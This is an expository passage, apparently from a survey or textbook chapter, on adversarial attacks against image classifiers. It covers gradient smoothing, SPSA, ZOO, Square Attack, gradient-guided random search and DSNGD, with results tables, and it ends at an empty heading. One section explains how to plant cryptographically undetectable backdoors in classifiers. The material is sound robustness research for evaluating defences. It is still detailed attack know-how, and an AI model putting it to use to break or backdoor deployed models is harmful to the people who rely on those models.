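Smoothing can also hide adversarial examples. In one dimension, a spike in the loss of height 1 and width 0.001 shrinks to a height of 0.013 at σ = 0.03. The shrinkage is much greater in many dimensions. Suppose an adversarial region is a cube that extends σ to either side of its centre in every pixel value. If noise is added to the image at the centre, each pixel value stays inside the cube with probability 0.683, so all 3,072 stay inside with probability 0.683 to the power 3,072, or about 10⁻⁵⁰⁹. The region would therefore have almost no effect on the smoothed loss at its centre. An attacker should use f_σ to choose directions but check the real model's prediction at each candidate image, and may need to reduce σ towards the end of the search.

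### Adversarial examples that no efficient search finds

Cryptography provides an extreme example of a hidden region. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) describes how to add a backdoor to a classifier with a digital signature scheme. The holder of the scheme's secret key can compute a valid signature for any message, and anyone can check it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly produce a new valid signature.

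The altered classifier checks whether small details of the input, such as the lowest-order bits of the pixel values, form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, it changes the label, and otherwise it returns the original classifier's answer. The holder of the key can sign any image by changing those details imperceptibly, so every image has a nearby adversarial example. Someone without the key who can query both classifiers cannot feasibly find even one image on which they differ.

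None of the estimators above would help find the backdoor. If one in 2¹²⁸ settings of the details is a valid signature, the backdoor changes the smoothed loss by a similarly tiny fraction, and 8,192 noisy samples would almost certainly all miss it. An attacker who knew the weights could see the signature check but would still lack the key needed to produce a valid signature. If the original classifier was robust, its backdoored version would show high robust accuracy under every feasible attack without the key, although the best possible attack would reduce that accuracy to nearly zero.

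Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss earlier work on learning tasks in which the classifier is robust only against attackers with limited computing power, so adversarial examples may exist that no efficient attacker can find. These constructions are deliberate and give no reason to think that ordinary training produces anything similar. But they rule out a general proof that some efficient attack, sampled or otherwise, will always find an adversarial example when one exists.

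## Experiments with attacks that use only the model's outputs

No attack is guaranteed to succeed in general, so researchers compare attacks by running them on the same model. If a function-value attack breaks many images that PGD could not, the model's gradients were probably masking adversarial examples. The opposite result is harder to interpret, because function-value attacks are noisy and may fail for lack of computation. Several later papers base their comparisons on the one Uesato and colleagues published in 2018.

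### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues define a model's adversarial risk as its average loss when the best possible attack chooses each image within the budget. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this risk is 1 minus the true robust accuracy. A real attack gives a measured risk, which can only be equal or lower. They call the difference obscurity:

obscurity = true adversarial risk − risk measured with a given attack

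Obscurity is the amount by which an attack overstates a model's robustness. A model may have high obscurity to one attack and almost none to a better one.

A model's obscurity to an attack is the gap between its true adversarial risk and the risk measured with that attack. Nobody can compute the true risk of a large network, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on the obscurity. If one attack leaves 75% of images correctly classified and another leaves 10%, the model's obscurity to the first attack is at least 65 percentage points. Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if some computationally feasible attack comes close to the true risk. They recommend designing models for transparency, partly because adversarial training has to find adversarial examples quickly.

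They also tried to predict obscurity before running any attack, mainly by asking two questions. The first was whether an attack that optimised its objective perfectly would be sure to fool the defended model. An attack computed on a substitute model fails this test, because its best possible result may still not transfer to the defended model. The second was whether gradient search could handle the objective, which it may not if the defence contains discrete operations or a long chain of computation. On these grounds they expected several published defences, but not adversarial training, to be obscured to the attacks used in the defences' original evaluations.

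### The SPSA attack step by step

The attack lowers the margin loss from the previous section,

J(x) = z_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of z_j(x)

where z_j is the logit of class j and y is the correct class. Uesato and colleagues prefer J to the usual loss because logits respond more linearly than probabilities to changes in the image. It also avoids the saturation that defeated attacks on distilled networks. An attacker who sees only probabilities can recover J by subtracting their logarithms, unless rounding has turned the smaller one into zero.

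The attack then runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Draw n lists of random signs, with one sign per pixel value.
3. For each list v, evaluate J at x + δv and at x − δv, and turn the differences into a gradient estimate with the SPSA formula given earlier.
4. Take a step that lowers J, using the optimiser Adam, which keeps a running average of past gradients and scales the step separately for each pixel value.
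5. Project the result back into the budget, as in PGD.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop once J falls below −5 or after 100 steps.

In the main experiments, the difference size δ and Adam's learning rate were both 0.01, and the batch size n was 8,192. Many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, δ is about 2.5/255. This exceeds the budget of 2/255 in the ImageNet experiments, so the attack measured the loss partly outside the region allowed for the final image. This does no harm, because the projection keeps the final image within the budget. A δ this large also makes the estimate smooth the loss over a distance comparable to the whole budget, which may help when the loss surface is jagged.

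SPSA soon became a standard tool. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, which they updated as the software grew, recommend it for models that are not differentiable or whose gradients do not point in useful directions. They built the library since a poorly implemented attack can make a model score well. They list four settings for SPSA (the budget, the number of steps, the step size and the difference size) but omit the number of random directions per step, which can greatly change the result.

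### Three function-value attacks on an undefended network

Uesato and colleagues compared SPSA with NES and with ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), a coordinate-wise attack that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) designed for large classifiers such as Inception v3. A full coordinate-wise gradient for Inception v3 takes 536,406 model evaluations. At 10 milliseconds per evaluation, a single step would take an hour and a half.

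ZOO therefore updates only a small batch of pixel values at a time. Chen and colleagues added several shortcuts for large images, including searching for a perturbation with fewer dimensions and sampling the important pixels first. They reported that ZOO was about as effective as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. Uesato and colleagues ran ZOO without the shortcuts in their comparison.

The attacks targeted an undefended ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier with 75% accuracy. Each attack ran for up to 300 steps on 100 images with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The figures are percentages of images still classified correctly.

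| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29 | 30 | 72 |
| 512 | 21 | 22 | 69 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 2 | 43 |
| 8,192 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

These figures are accuracies, although the heading of the original table labels them attack success rates. The accompanying text describes them as accuracies, and they fall as the attacks get more computation.

SPSA and NES differ by at most one image in any row, so choosing random signs or Gaussian noise for the directions makes little difference. Both work despite very poor gradient estimates. If the loss were linear, an estimate from 2,048 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.12 with the true gradient for an image this size, yet accuracy fell to 2%. This is partly because the errors in successive estimates are independent, so they tend to cancel over many steps while the small component in the right direction adds up.

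ZOO did much worse at every batch size. At 256 estimates per step, it can reach at most 76,800 of the 150,528 pixel values in 300 steps, assuming 224 × 224 color images. This limit does not explain the result in the second row, where ZOO makes slightly more updates than there are pixel values. That many coordinate-wise estimates could recover the whole gradient of a linear loss, but ZOO lowered accuracy only to 69%. If it picks each batch at random, it leaves more than a third of the pixel values untouched. Changing a single pixel value also affects the output very little, so rounding errors may matter.

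These results support the group's view that the choice of method matters little, but only when choosing between SPSA and NES or when computation is plentiful. An evaluator who used plain ZOO with only 512 estimates per step would have concluded that an undefended network was fairly robust.

Attacks on smaller images need far less computation. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, all three attacks reduced accuracy to 0% within 32,768 model evaluations. SPSA brought accuracy below 5% after 2,048 evaluations, a third of the number needed to estimate one full gradient coordinate by coordinate.

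### Four defences that failed

Uesato and colleagues then attacked published defences. For each defence, they first ran an evaluation like the one in its paper and then ran a stronger attack on the complete system. They used 1,000 images for every defence except PixelDefend.

| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Stronger attack | Accuracy under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
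| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | SPSA | about 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | PGD through the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | Averaged gradients | about 1% |

JPEG compression is meant to remove small adversarial changes before the classifier sees the image. Its rounding step prevents backpropagation from giving a useful gradient. The original evaluation got around this by computing adversarial images on the undefended classifier and then compressing them. Compression disrupted some of these images, which accounts for the 15%. SPSA queried the compressor and classifier together, so it looked for changes that survive compression and found them for every image.

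PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, a generative model that estimates how probable an image is. Before classification, the defence changes each pixel value by up to 16/255 to make the image more probable. Gradients vanish when they are propagated back through this long optimisation. Its designers therefore considered an attack on the full system impractical, and the strongest attack in their tests was FGSM transferred from the undefended network. SPSA uses only the final output, so the long optimisation slows each query but does not otherwise affect the attack.

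The slowness limited the experiment to 100 images, so the true accuracy under this attack could plausibly lie between 5% and 18%. Uesato and colleagues also used their own gradient-based version of the purifier, which optimises the probability faster than the original pixel-by-pixel search. They warn that a defence that requires a lot of computation is itself a source of obscurity, since a longer attack might find more adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues independently broke PixelDefend with BPDA.

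The same PixelCNN can serve as a detector that rejects improbable images. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of clean images, it caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples. Uesato and colleagues then added a term to the attack's objective that rewards high probability under the PixelCNN. PGD found images that fooled the classifier and had higher probability under the PixelCNN than the originals. The detector caught none of them, because it had relied on the low probability of ordinary PGD examples, which the added term removed.

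Breaking the other two defences did not require a function-value attack. The high-level guided denoiser, a neural network that cleans images before classification, won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of which defence they would face. Its designers called their strongest test "white-box", but they computed the attack on the classifier without the denoiser. The denoiser is differentiable, so PGD can attack it and the classifier together, and doing so reduced accuracy from 75% to 0%.

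The random-resizing defence came second in the same competition. The attack in the original test targeted the average prediction over 21 fixed combinations of the defence's random sizes and positions, so the resulting images could be overfitted to those combinations. An attack that drew a new random combination for each gradient step, a form of EOT, reduced accuracy to about 1%.

In all four cases, the high score came from an attack that did not target the complete defended system. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against relying on transfer attacks than for using SPSA in particular. SPSA's practical advantage is that an evaluator can run it on a complicated system without working out which part blocks the gradient.

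### Where SPSA found nothing new

The adversarially trained network behaved differently, keeping 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only two of 1,000 images. Uesato and colleagues had looked for a subtler form of the masking that one-step training causes, but found that the two attacks reached similar margins on almost every image. They called the result "far from conclusive" but took it as further evidence that PGD is close to the best possible attack on such networks.

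The group repeated the check a year later on a stronger model in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019). The model was a CIFAR-10 network trained with UAT++, which adds a large set of unlabelled images to adversarial training. Its accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA with 8,192 samples and 40 steps, and 61.1% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts. SPSA rarely reached a lower margin than PGD, and the group concluded that masking did not explain the model's performance.

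Another result in the same paper shows a limit of this check. A third attack, MultiTargeted, tries separately to push each image into each wrong class, and it reduced accuracy to 56.3%. SPSA and PGD had therefore overstated the model's robustness by at least 8.6 and 4.8 points, respectively. MultiTargeted uses ordinary gradients, so its advantage must come from its objective and the extra runs. PGD and SPSA both lowered a margin measured against whichever wrong class was closest at the time, and they could get stuck in the same places. Uesato and colleagues also found a few images on which PGD's final loss varied between restarts. They regarded this variation as evidence of masking on those images, which the comparison with SPSA had not revealed.

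An SPSA check can thus find gradient masking that disappears when the attacker measures the loss at nearby points instead of relying on the local gradient. It is much less informative about other reasons why PGD fails. How much it can find also depends on how much computation it uses, and some recent work uses very little.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, ran SPSA and PGD on kernel machines, which classify an image by its weighted similarity to the training images. For SPSA, they used 16 random directions per step on most models and 32 on some. On images of 784 pixels, a gradient estimate from 16 directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with the true gradient if the loss is linear. For one model of handwritten Japanese characters, at a perturbation budget of 32/255, accuracy was 72.8% under SPSA and 35.5% under PGD. SPSA was also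 weaker than PGD on most of their other models, and they took this pattern as confirmation that no gradient masking was present. That conclusion seems too strong, because an attack that trails PGD by 37 percentage points on a model with useful gradients could also miss a moderate amount of masking.

Severe masking still appears in one of their models, which approximates a kernel machine with 50,000 random features. At a budget of 8/255, PGD left it with 84.6% accuracy on the same characters, while SPSA with only 16 directions reduced accuracy to 30.1%. At 20/255 the figures were 81.1% and 8.6%. The masking probably arises because this Laplacian model draws the weights of its random features from a heavy-tailed distribution. A few features would then oscillate very rapidly as the image changes and cover the loss surface with fine ripples, like the rippled line in the previous section. Yadav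 and colleagues mention the heavy tails as a reason why the robustness of these models varies so much, but do not trace the masking to them. At 8/255, PGD was the stronger attack on the Gaussian version of the model, which lacks the heavy tails. That version kept 42.9% accuracy under PGD and 49.2% under SPSA.

### Random search

Function-value attacks can work without estimating a gradient. In random search, the attacker proposes a change, runs the model once, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The attacker uses the outputs only to decide which of two images is better, and never divides by a small distance or averages over directions.

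Square Attack is the best-known example. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, start by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers every colour channel by the full budget ε. They then repeat three steps:

1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, set the whole square to either +ε or −ε relative to the original image, at random.
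3. Keep the new image if it lowers the margin loss, and otherwise discard it.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from about 50 pixels on a side to 3 over 10,000 queries on an ImageNet image. Nearly every pixel value stays at the limit of the perturbation budget throughout, because successful perturbations usually lie there.

The attack is efficient mostly because of the shape of its proposals. Convolutional networks process an image through small square filters, and a square patch of constant colour completely covers more of these filters than any other shape of the same area. On a ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, the attack took 401 queries on average when it changed a scattered set of pixels with independent signs, and 73 when it changed squares with one sign per colour channel.

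Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores, needed 727 queries on the same network and failed on 1.4% of images, while Square Attack failed on none. On another network, VGG-16, Square Attack needed a median of one query, so the stripes alone fooled the model on at least half the images. The budget here is more than six times as large as in the comparison of SPSA, NES and ZOO, so the two experiments' query counts are not comparable.

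Random search is also less vulnerable to masking than gradient estimation. A square that switches from −ε to +ε moves each of its pixel values across the whole allowed range, so it can jump over bumps that would trap an attack taking small steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on models already known to mask their gradients. The table gives the robust accuracies in percent. Its first two rows are for a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel value. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with a limit on the total (Euclidean) distance instead. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing are training methods that restrict the logits.

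| Model and budget | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, distance 2.0 | 79.6 | 59.8 | 80.1 | 16.7 |
| Digit classifier, distance 2.5 | 69.2 | 36.0 | 32.4 | 2.4 |
| Clean logit pairing, digits, ε = 0.3 | 62.4 | 4.1 | 33.3 | 6.1 |
| Logit squeezing, digits, ε = 0.3 | 70.6 | 5.0 | 37.3 | 2.6 |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 27.0 | 1.7 | 27.7 | 7.2 |

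PGD had 10,000 restarts in the third and fourth rows and 100 in the others. Square Attack had a single run of 10,000 or 20,000 queries. Bandits did no better than one run of PGD in the first and last rows, so replacing backpropagation with estimated gradients does not always make an attack stronger. PGD with many restarts beat Square Attack in two rows, so an evaluator with the model's weights has reason to run both.

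When a model's gradients are reliable, attacks that follow them usually work better than attacks that use only its outputs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies toy models for which theory gives the best possible perturbation. In the largest of these models, the cosine similarity with that perturbation was 0.97 for PGD, which follows gradients, compared with 0.79 for SPSA and 0.55 for Square Attack, which use only outputs.

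### Proposing with the gradient and accepting with the loss

If gradients help on some models and mislead on others, an attack can use them to suggest changes and use the model's output to decide which changes to accept. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) does this for attacks that may change only k pixels but can give each one any colour.

Gradients are unusually hard to rely on in this setting because every change is large. Turning one pixel from black to white moves an image by a Euclidean distance of √3, or about 1.73. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it about as far, 1.74. PGD covers that distance in small steps and computes a new gradient after each, whereas the pixel attack covers it in a single step.

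The paper works out when a gradient can be trusted over such a jump. Let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to one pixel's C colour values, and let v be the change to them. The gradient predicts that the margin will change by g·v. Suppose the gradient itself changes by at most λ per unit of distance as the pixel's colour changes. Adding up this drift along the path gives an error of at most λ|v|²/2. No colour value can change by more than 1, so |v|² is at most C, and

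|actual change − g·v| ≤ λC/2

The change is therefore certain to lower the margin if the predicted reduction exceeds λC/2, which is 1.5λ for a colour image. So whether a gradient is reliable depends on its size relative to the curvature of the loss. A masked gradient close to zero can never meet this condition.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and nobody knows λ for a real network. The paper therefore measured reliability directly, by changing single pixels and comparing the actual effects with the predicted ones. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet models. On two robust ImageNet networks, changing the pixels with the highest predicted benefit to the attacker made the margin slightly worse for the attacker on average.

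The resulting attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), keeps a set of k changed pixels. At each step it removes some and adds others, choosing at random but favouring those that the gradient indicates. It sets each new pixel's colours to their extreme values according to the gradient's signs, then runs the model and keeps the new set only if the margin falls. It does not try the same pixel again until it has accepted a change, because the gradient stays the same until then and the search would otherwise keep choosing the same few pixels.

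The usual benchmark for this kind of attack is sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble that combines Sparse-RS with two versions of sPGD. Sparse-RS is a random search derived from Square Attack, while sPGD follows gradients and accepts every step. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for five of the 18 main settings. Each row uses the better version of sPGD.

| Model | Pixels changed | sPGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
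|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against sPGD (sTRADES) | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sPGD (sAT) | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to small changes in every pixel | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to small Euclidean distances | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

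In 17 of the 18 settings, GRS matched or beat the best single member of the ensemble and was stronger than the whole ensemble or within one point of it. The exception is the fourth row, where sPGD did better. GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight settings. It takes three units of computation, compared with up to seven for the ensemble. GRS needs gradients, so it cannot replace Sparse-RS when an attacker sees only the model's outputs.

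The acceptance rule mattered most. When GRS accepted every proposal, as sPGD does, its failure rate rose by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points. A calculation in the paper shows why, using a case where the gradient carries no information. The attacker may change 20 of 1,024 pixels, and needs 10 of them to be among the 50 that help. An attacker who accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while swapping one pixel at random and keeping only improvements takes about 300 steps.

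The two models in the top rows show how much a defence can gain by training against a single attack. Their gradients are misleading, since the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel are negatively correlated. An evaluator using only sPGD would measure 75% robust accuracy for the sAT model, 40 points more than under random search. Yet GRS, which takes its proposals from those same gradients, beat random search by 3.4 points on the sTRADES model, and the paper's measurements of single-pixel changes do not explain how.

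## Experiments with gradients averaged over nearby points

GRS uses the gradient at the current image to propose changes, then uses the loss to filter out the bad ones. An attacker who has the model's weights can also try to obtain a better gradient by averaging the gradients at many noisy copies of the image. The attacker adds this noise, whereas in EOT the randomness comes from the defence.

### An attack built for transfer

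Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced the first attack of this kind in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They wanted images computed on one network (the source) to fool another that the attacker cannot see (the target), and were not trying to overcome masking. They reasoned that two accurate networks must agree on the broad shape of the loss, while each has small fluctuations of its own. A gradient taken at a single point reflects the source's fluctuations, which the target does not share.

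Their variance-reduced attack replaces the gradient in PGD with an average over m noisy copies:

G = (1/m) · Σ ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ + ξᵢ, y)

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(G) ]

Each noise pattern ξᵢ contains an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. In the main comparison on ImageNet, both the budget and σ were 15/255. The averaging attack took five steps with 20 noisy copies each, and the ordinary attack took 100 steps, so both computed 100 gradients per image. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled the target for four of the 20 pairs of networks.

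| Source | Target | Ordinary gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 50.1 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-34 | VGG-19 | 49.1 | 74.5 |
| VGG-13 | ResNet-34 | 25.1 | 54.1 |
| VGG-13 | VGG-19 | 90.6 | 96.4 |

Averaging helped in all 20 pairs, and more copies gave better results. The best width depended on the source and was about 15/255 for ResNet-18 and 20/255 for DenseNet-161. Averaging did little when the source was LeNet, an old CIFAR-10 network with only 76.9% accuracy. One-step attacks from LeNet fooled ResNet-20 on 29.0% of images without averaging and 28.7% with it.

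Wu and colleagues split the gradient of a ResNet-34 into its averaged direction and the remainder at right angles to it, then moved an image along each. A small move in either direction caused an error on ResNet-34 itself, but only the averaged direction had this effect on DenseNet-121. The remainder, which averaging discards, was therefore useful against ResNet-34. An attacker who has the target's weights does not need a direction that also works on other networks, so better transfer is little reason to expect a better white-box attack. The experiment thus points to a narrower conclusion than Wu and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary networks also mask their gradients to some extent.

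### Reusing one noisy gradient per step

Schwinn and colleagues used the same average, which they call a sampled nonlocal gradient, to attack defended models whose weights they had. On MNIST, the attack's success levelled off only at around 500 samples per step. At that rate, an attacker limited to 2,000 gradients per image could take only four steps. In an earlier version of their paper, they used only four samples per step, and robust accuracy was 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points lower than under PGD.

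DSNGD avoids most of this computation by keeping old gradients. Inside PGD, it works as follows:

1. Add noise of width σ to the current image xₜ, and clip the result to valid pixel values. Call this noisy copy x̂ₜ.
2. Backpropagate once, at x̂ₜ, and store the gradient.
3. Give every gradient stored so far a weight that falls with the distance between its noisy copy and the current image.
4. Add up the weighted gradients, take the sign of the sum, move the image by α in that direction and project it back into the budget.
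5. Adjust σ for this image, using the derivative of the loss with respect to σ.

By the hundredth step, the attack averages 100 gradients but has computed only one per step. Storing 400 gradients for a CIFAR-10 image takes only about 5 megabytes. However, the old gradients were computed at earlier images, so they may no longer describe the loss around the current one.

To reduce the influence of gradients from distant points, the attack gives each stored gradient the weight exp(−β × distance), with β = 10. If distance means the largest difference in any pixel value, two images within the budget are at most 2ε apart. On MNIST, where ε = 0.3, the weight at that distance is exp(−6), or about 0.002, so gradients from the far side of the budget have almost no effect. On CIFAR-10, where ε = 8/255, it is exp(−0.63), or about 0.53, so old gradients are discounted far less. After 400 steps on CIFAR-10,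 the newest gradient has at most about 0.5% of the total weight, and the attack follows something close to a plain average of all the gradients so far. Scaling β inversely with ε would make the rule behave similarly on both datasets.

The update for σ is odd as printed:

σₜ₊₁ = σₜ − λ · ∂L/∂σ

Here λ is a learning rate. The minus sign changes σ to lower the loss at the noisy copy, while the attack moves the image to raise the loss. If the noise is Gaussian and clipping is ignored, the average of ∂L/∂σ over many draws is σ times the sum of the smoothed loss's second derivatives, one per pixel value. This sum is positive in a valley of the loss and negative near a peak, so the printed rule narrows the noise in valleys and widens it near peaks. An attacker would probably want the opposite, with wide noise to find the way out of a valley and narrow noise to settle on a peak. A program that minimises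 the negative of the loss would produce that behaviour with the same minus sign, so the formula may just contain a notation error. Anyone who reimplements the attack from the paper should check the sign.

The earlier version used simpler schedules, which divided σ by 1.05 after every step, by 2 at every restart, or both. All of them helped on average, by up to 1.4 points on a single kind of model. This fits the theoretical expectation that an attack may need less smoothing towards the end of its search.

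### Nine kinds of defended model

Schwinn and colleagues compared the attacks on MNIST (ε = 0.3), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing, ε = 0.15) and CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255). On each dataset they trained five networks with PGD examples and five with a fast method that uses FGSM from a random starting point. They also attacked three networks that other researchers had released. Two were trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images. The third used a defence that restricts the network's hidden space (HSR).

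Every attack ran on the same 1,000 test images. The gradient-based attacks other than FGSM could use up to 2,000 model evaluations per image. DSNGD split these into five runs of 400 steps, while PGD was tried with between 5 and 100 restarts. SPSA had a separate, much larger limit. N-PGD is PGD with Nesterov momentum, and B&B is an attack that follows the boundary between correctly and incorrectly classified images. The figures are robust accuracies in percent, averaged over the networks where five were tested.

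| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | N-PGD | B&B | DSNGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast training | 99.2 | 96.4 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 85.0 | 92.8 |
| MNIST, PGD training | 99.0 | 97.0 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 90.8 | 90.1 | 95.0 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 99.5 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 90.6 | 89.9 | 92.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fast training | 85.4 | 74.8 | 60.4 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 58.4 | 66.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD training | 85.7 | 83.2 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 70.2 | 67.6 | 74.2 |
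| CIFAR-10, fast training | 83.6 | 54.0 | 43.4 | 44.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 49.1 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 79.7 | 55.0 | 48.4 | 49.6 | 48.6 | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.9 | 63.2 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 58.3 | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-10, HSR | 89.3 | 60.2 | 27.1 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.1 |

DSNGD beat PGD in all nine rows. The gain was between 1.3 and 3.8 points in seven of them, 6.4 points on the fast-trained CIFAR-10 networks, and 27.1 points on HSR. SPSA was weaker than PGD in every row despite its larger allowance. If these models mask their gradients, SPSA did not reveal it. The evidence for masking comes from the attacks that still use backpropagation.

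A gain of 1.3 points is 13 images out of 1,000. The gradients of PGD-trained networks seem good enough for plain PGD to find most of the adversarial examples that DSNGD finds, which agrees with the earlier comparisons of PGD and SPSA on such networks.

Results varied widely between training runs. On the fast-trained Fashion-MNIST networks, the standard deviation over the five networks was 8 points for both PGD and DSNGD, four times the gain from DSNGD. This variation affects the comparison less because both attacks ran on the same five networks, and networks that resisted one attack tended to resist the other. In the earlier version, wherever the four-sample attack had the best average, it also had the best result on each individual network, with one exception.

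Across the five fast-trained CIFAR-10 networks, DSNGD lowered robust accuracy by an average of 6.4 points more than PGD. One network, where the difference was 21.4 points, accounts for 4.3 points of that average; the difference on the other four averaged about 2.7 points. An evaluator would therefore learn more from the five separate results than from their average. The B&B figure for these networks fell from 45.8% in the earlier version to 37.0%, while the PGD figure stayed at 43.4%, so the networks were probably the same and the B&B settings had changed.

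### When averaging can help

Fast training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, which is a partial explanation for the odd network. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tracks gradient alignment, a measure of how well gradients at nearby points agree (1 is perfect agreement). In a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the training data.

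These two values show how much an attacker can gain by averaging. Suppose that gradients at two random points near the image have equal lengths and a cosine of c. The average of N such gradients then has a cosine of

1 / √(1 + (1 − c)/(cN))

with the nonlocal gradient. At c = 0.95, a single gradient already has a cosine of 0.97, so averaging can add almost nothing. At c = 0.05, a single gradient has a cosine of 0.22, the average of 25 has 0.75 and the average of 100 has 0.92. Averaging should therefore make little difference on a network with a smooth loss and a lot of difference on a distorted one, provided that the nonlocal gradient leads to adversarial examples.

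However, none of the five networks can have fully collapsed, because a single accuracy near zero would have made the standard deviation of the PGD results at least 20 points instead of 6. The odd network probably had a partly distorted loss, with bumps large enough to mislead PGD on many images. Schwinn and colleagues noticed that the loss surfaces of fast-trained networks were generally less smooth. In the earlier version, they plotted the loss around an image for three networks. The gain from averaging was 4.1 points for the network with the most irregular surface, 1.2 for the next and 0.1 for the smoothest. They warn that such plots show only a two-dimensional slice of the surface.

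They also checked whether averaging makes the attack's direction more consistent. For suitable values of σ, the cosine between successive steps rose, so the attack changed direction less often. A consistent direction can still be wrong, but together with the higher success rates, this result supports their explanation.

The paper describes DSNGD attacks as 35% faster than PGD on average. They took 74% as long (100/74 is 1.35), which saves about a quarter of the time. It is unclear from the algorithm why they are faster, since both attacks compute one gradient per step. The four-sample attack in the earlier version took 75% as long as PGD because it ran four noisy copies forward and then backpropagated once through their average loss. In the same comparison, B&B took about 4.5 times as long as PGD, and SPSA about 21 times.

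### The hidden-space defence

The largest gain came on HSR, a defence that Mustafa, Khan and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) to improve robustness even without adversarial training. They argued that small changes to an image can alter a network's decision because images of different classes lie close together in its hidden layers. Their training therefore adds a second loss that pulls each image's features towards a learned centre for its class and pushes them away from the centres of the other classes, at several depths in the network.

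On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, an ordinary network had 0.01% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and the same network with the added loss had 27.2%. Adding PGD training raised this to 46.7%. Mustafa and colleagues also attacked the combined loss, with access to the learned centres, and accuracy hardly changed.

They gave three reasons to think that the defence does not mask gradients. Many-step attacks did better than FGSM, which left accuracy at 67.7%. White-box attacks did better than images transferred from another network, which left accuracy at 76.4% under PGD. Accuracy also fell steadily to zero as the budget grew. One would expect these results whether the model's gradients are useful on all images or useful on some and useless on others. PGD broke nearly three quarters of the images, which is enough to pass all three tests while still missing adversarial examples for the rest.

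DSNGD and B&B found adversarial examples for every image. SPSA, which uses only function values, left robust accuracy at 42.1% and would not have revealed how weak the defence was. Croce and Hein (2020) had already reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 0.28% with AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The experiment therefore shows that DSNGD can recover a known result.

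Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, found what had stopped PGD on the same defence. Its logits are unusually large, so they saturate the softmax, as in a distilled network, and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. The paper tested an improved form of PGD on HSR with several losses and without averaging over nearby points. Accuracy was 19.12% under the usual loss, 0.10% under a loss that compares the logits directly, and 0.05% under one that also divides by a difference between logits, so that their overall size no longer matters.

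An attacker can thus break HSR by changing one formula, with no noise and no stored gradients. Averaging probably works because a noisy copy may land where the softmax is not quite saturated and return a tiny but nonzero gradient. DSNGD stores that gradient, and the sign function turns it into a full-sized step, even if the gradient at the current image is exactly zero. The 27.1 points are good evidence that averaging can get past a saturated softmax, but they don't show much about how it performs on jagged loss surfaces, which motivated the method.

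### Following the border

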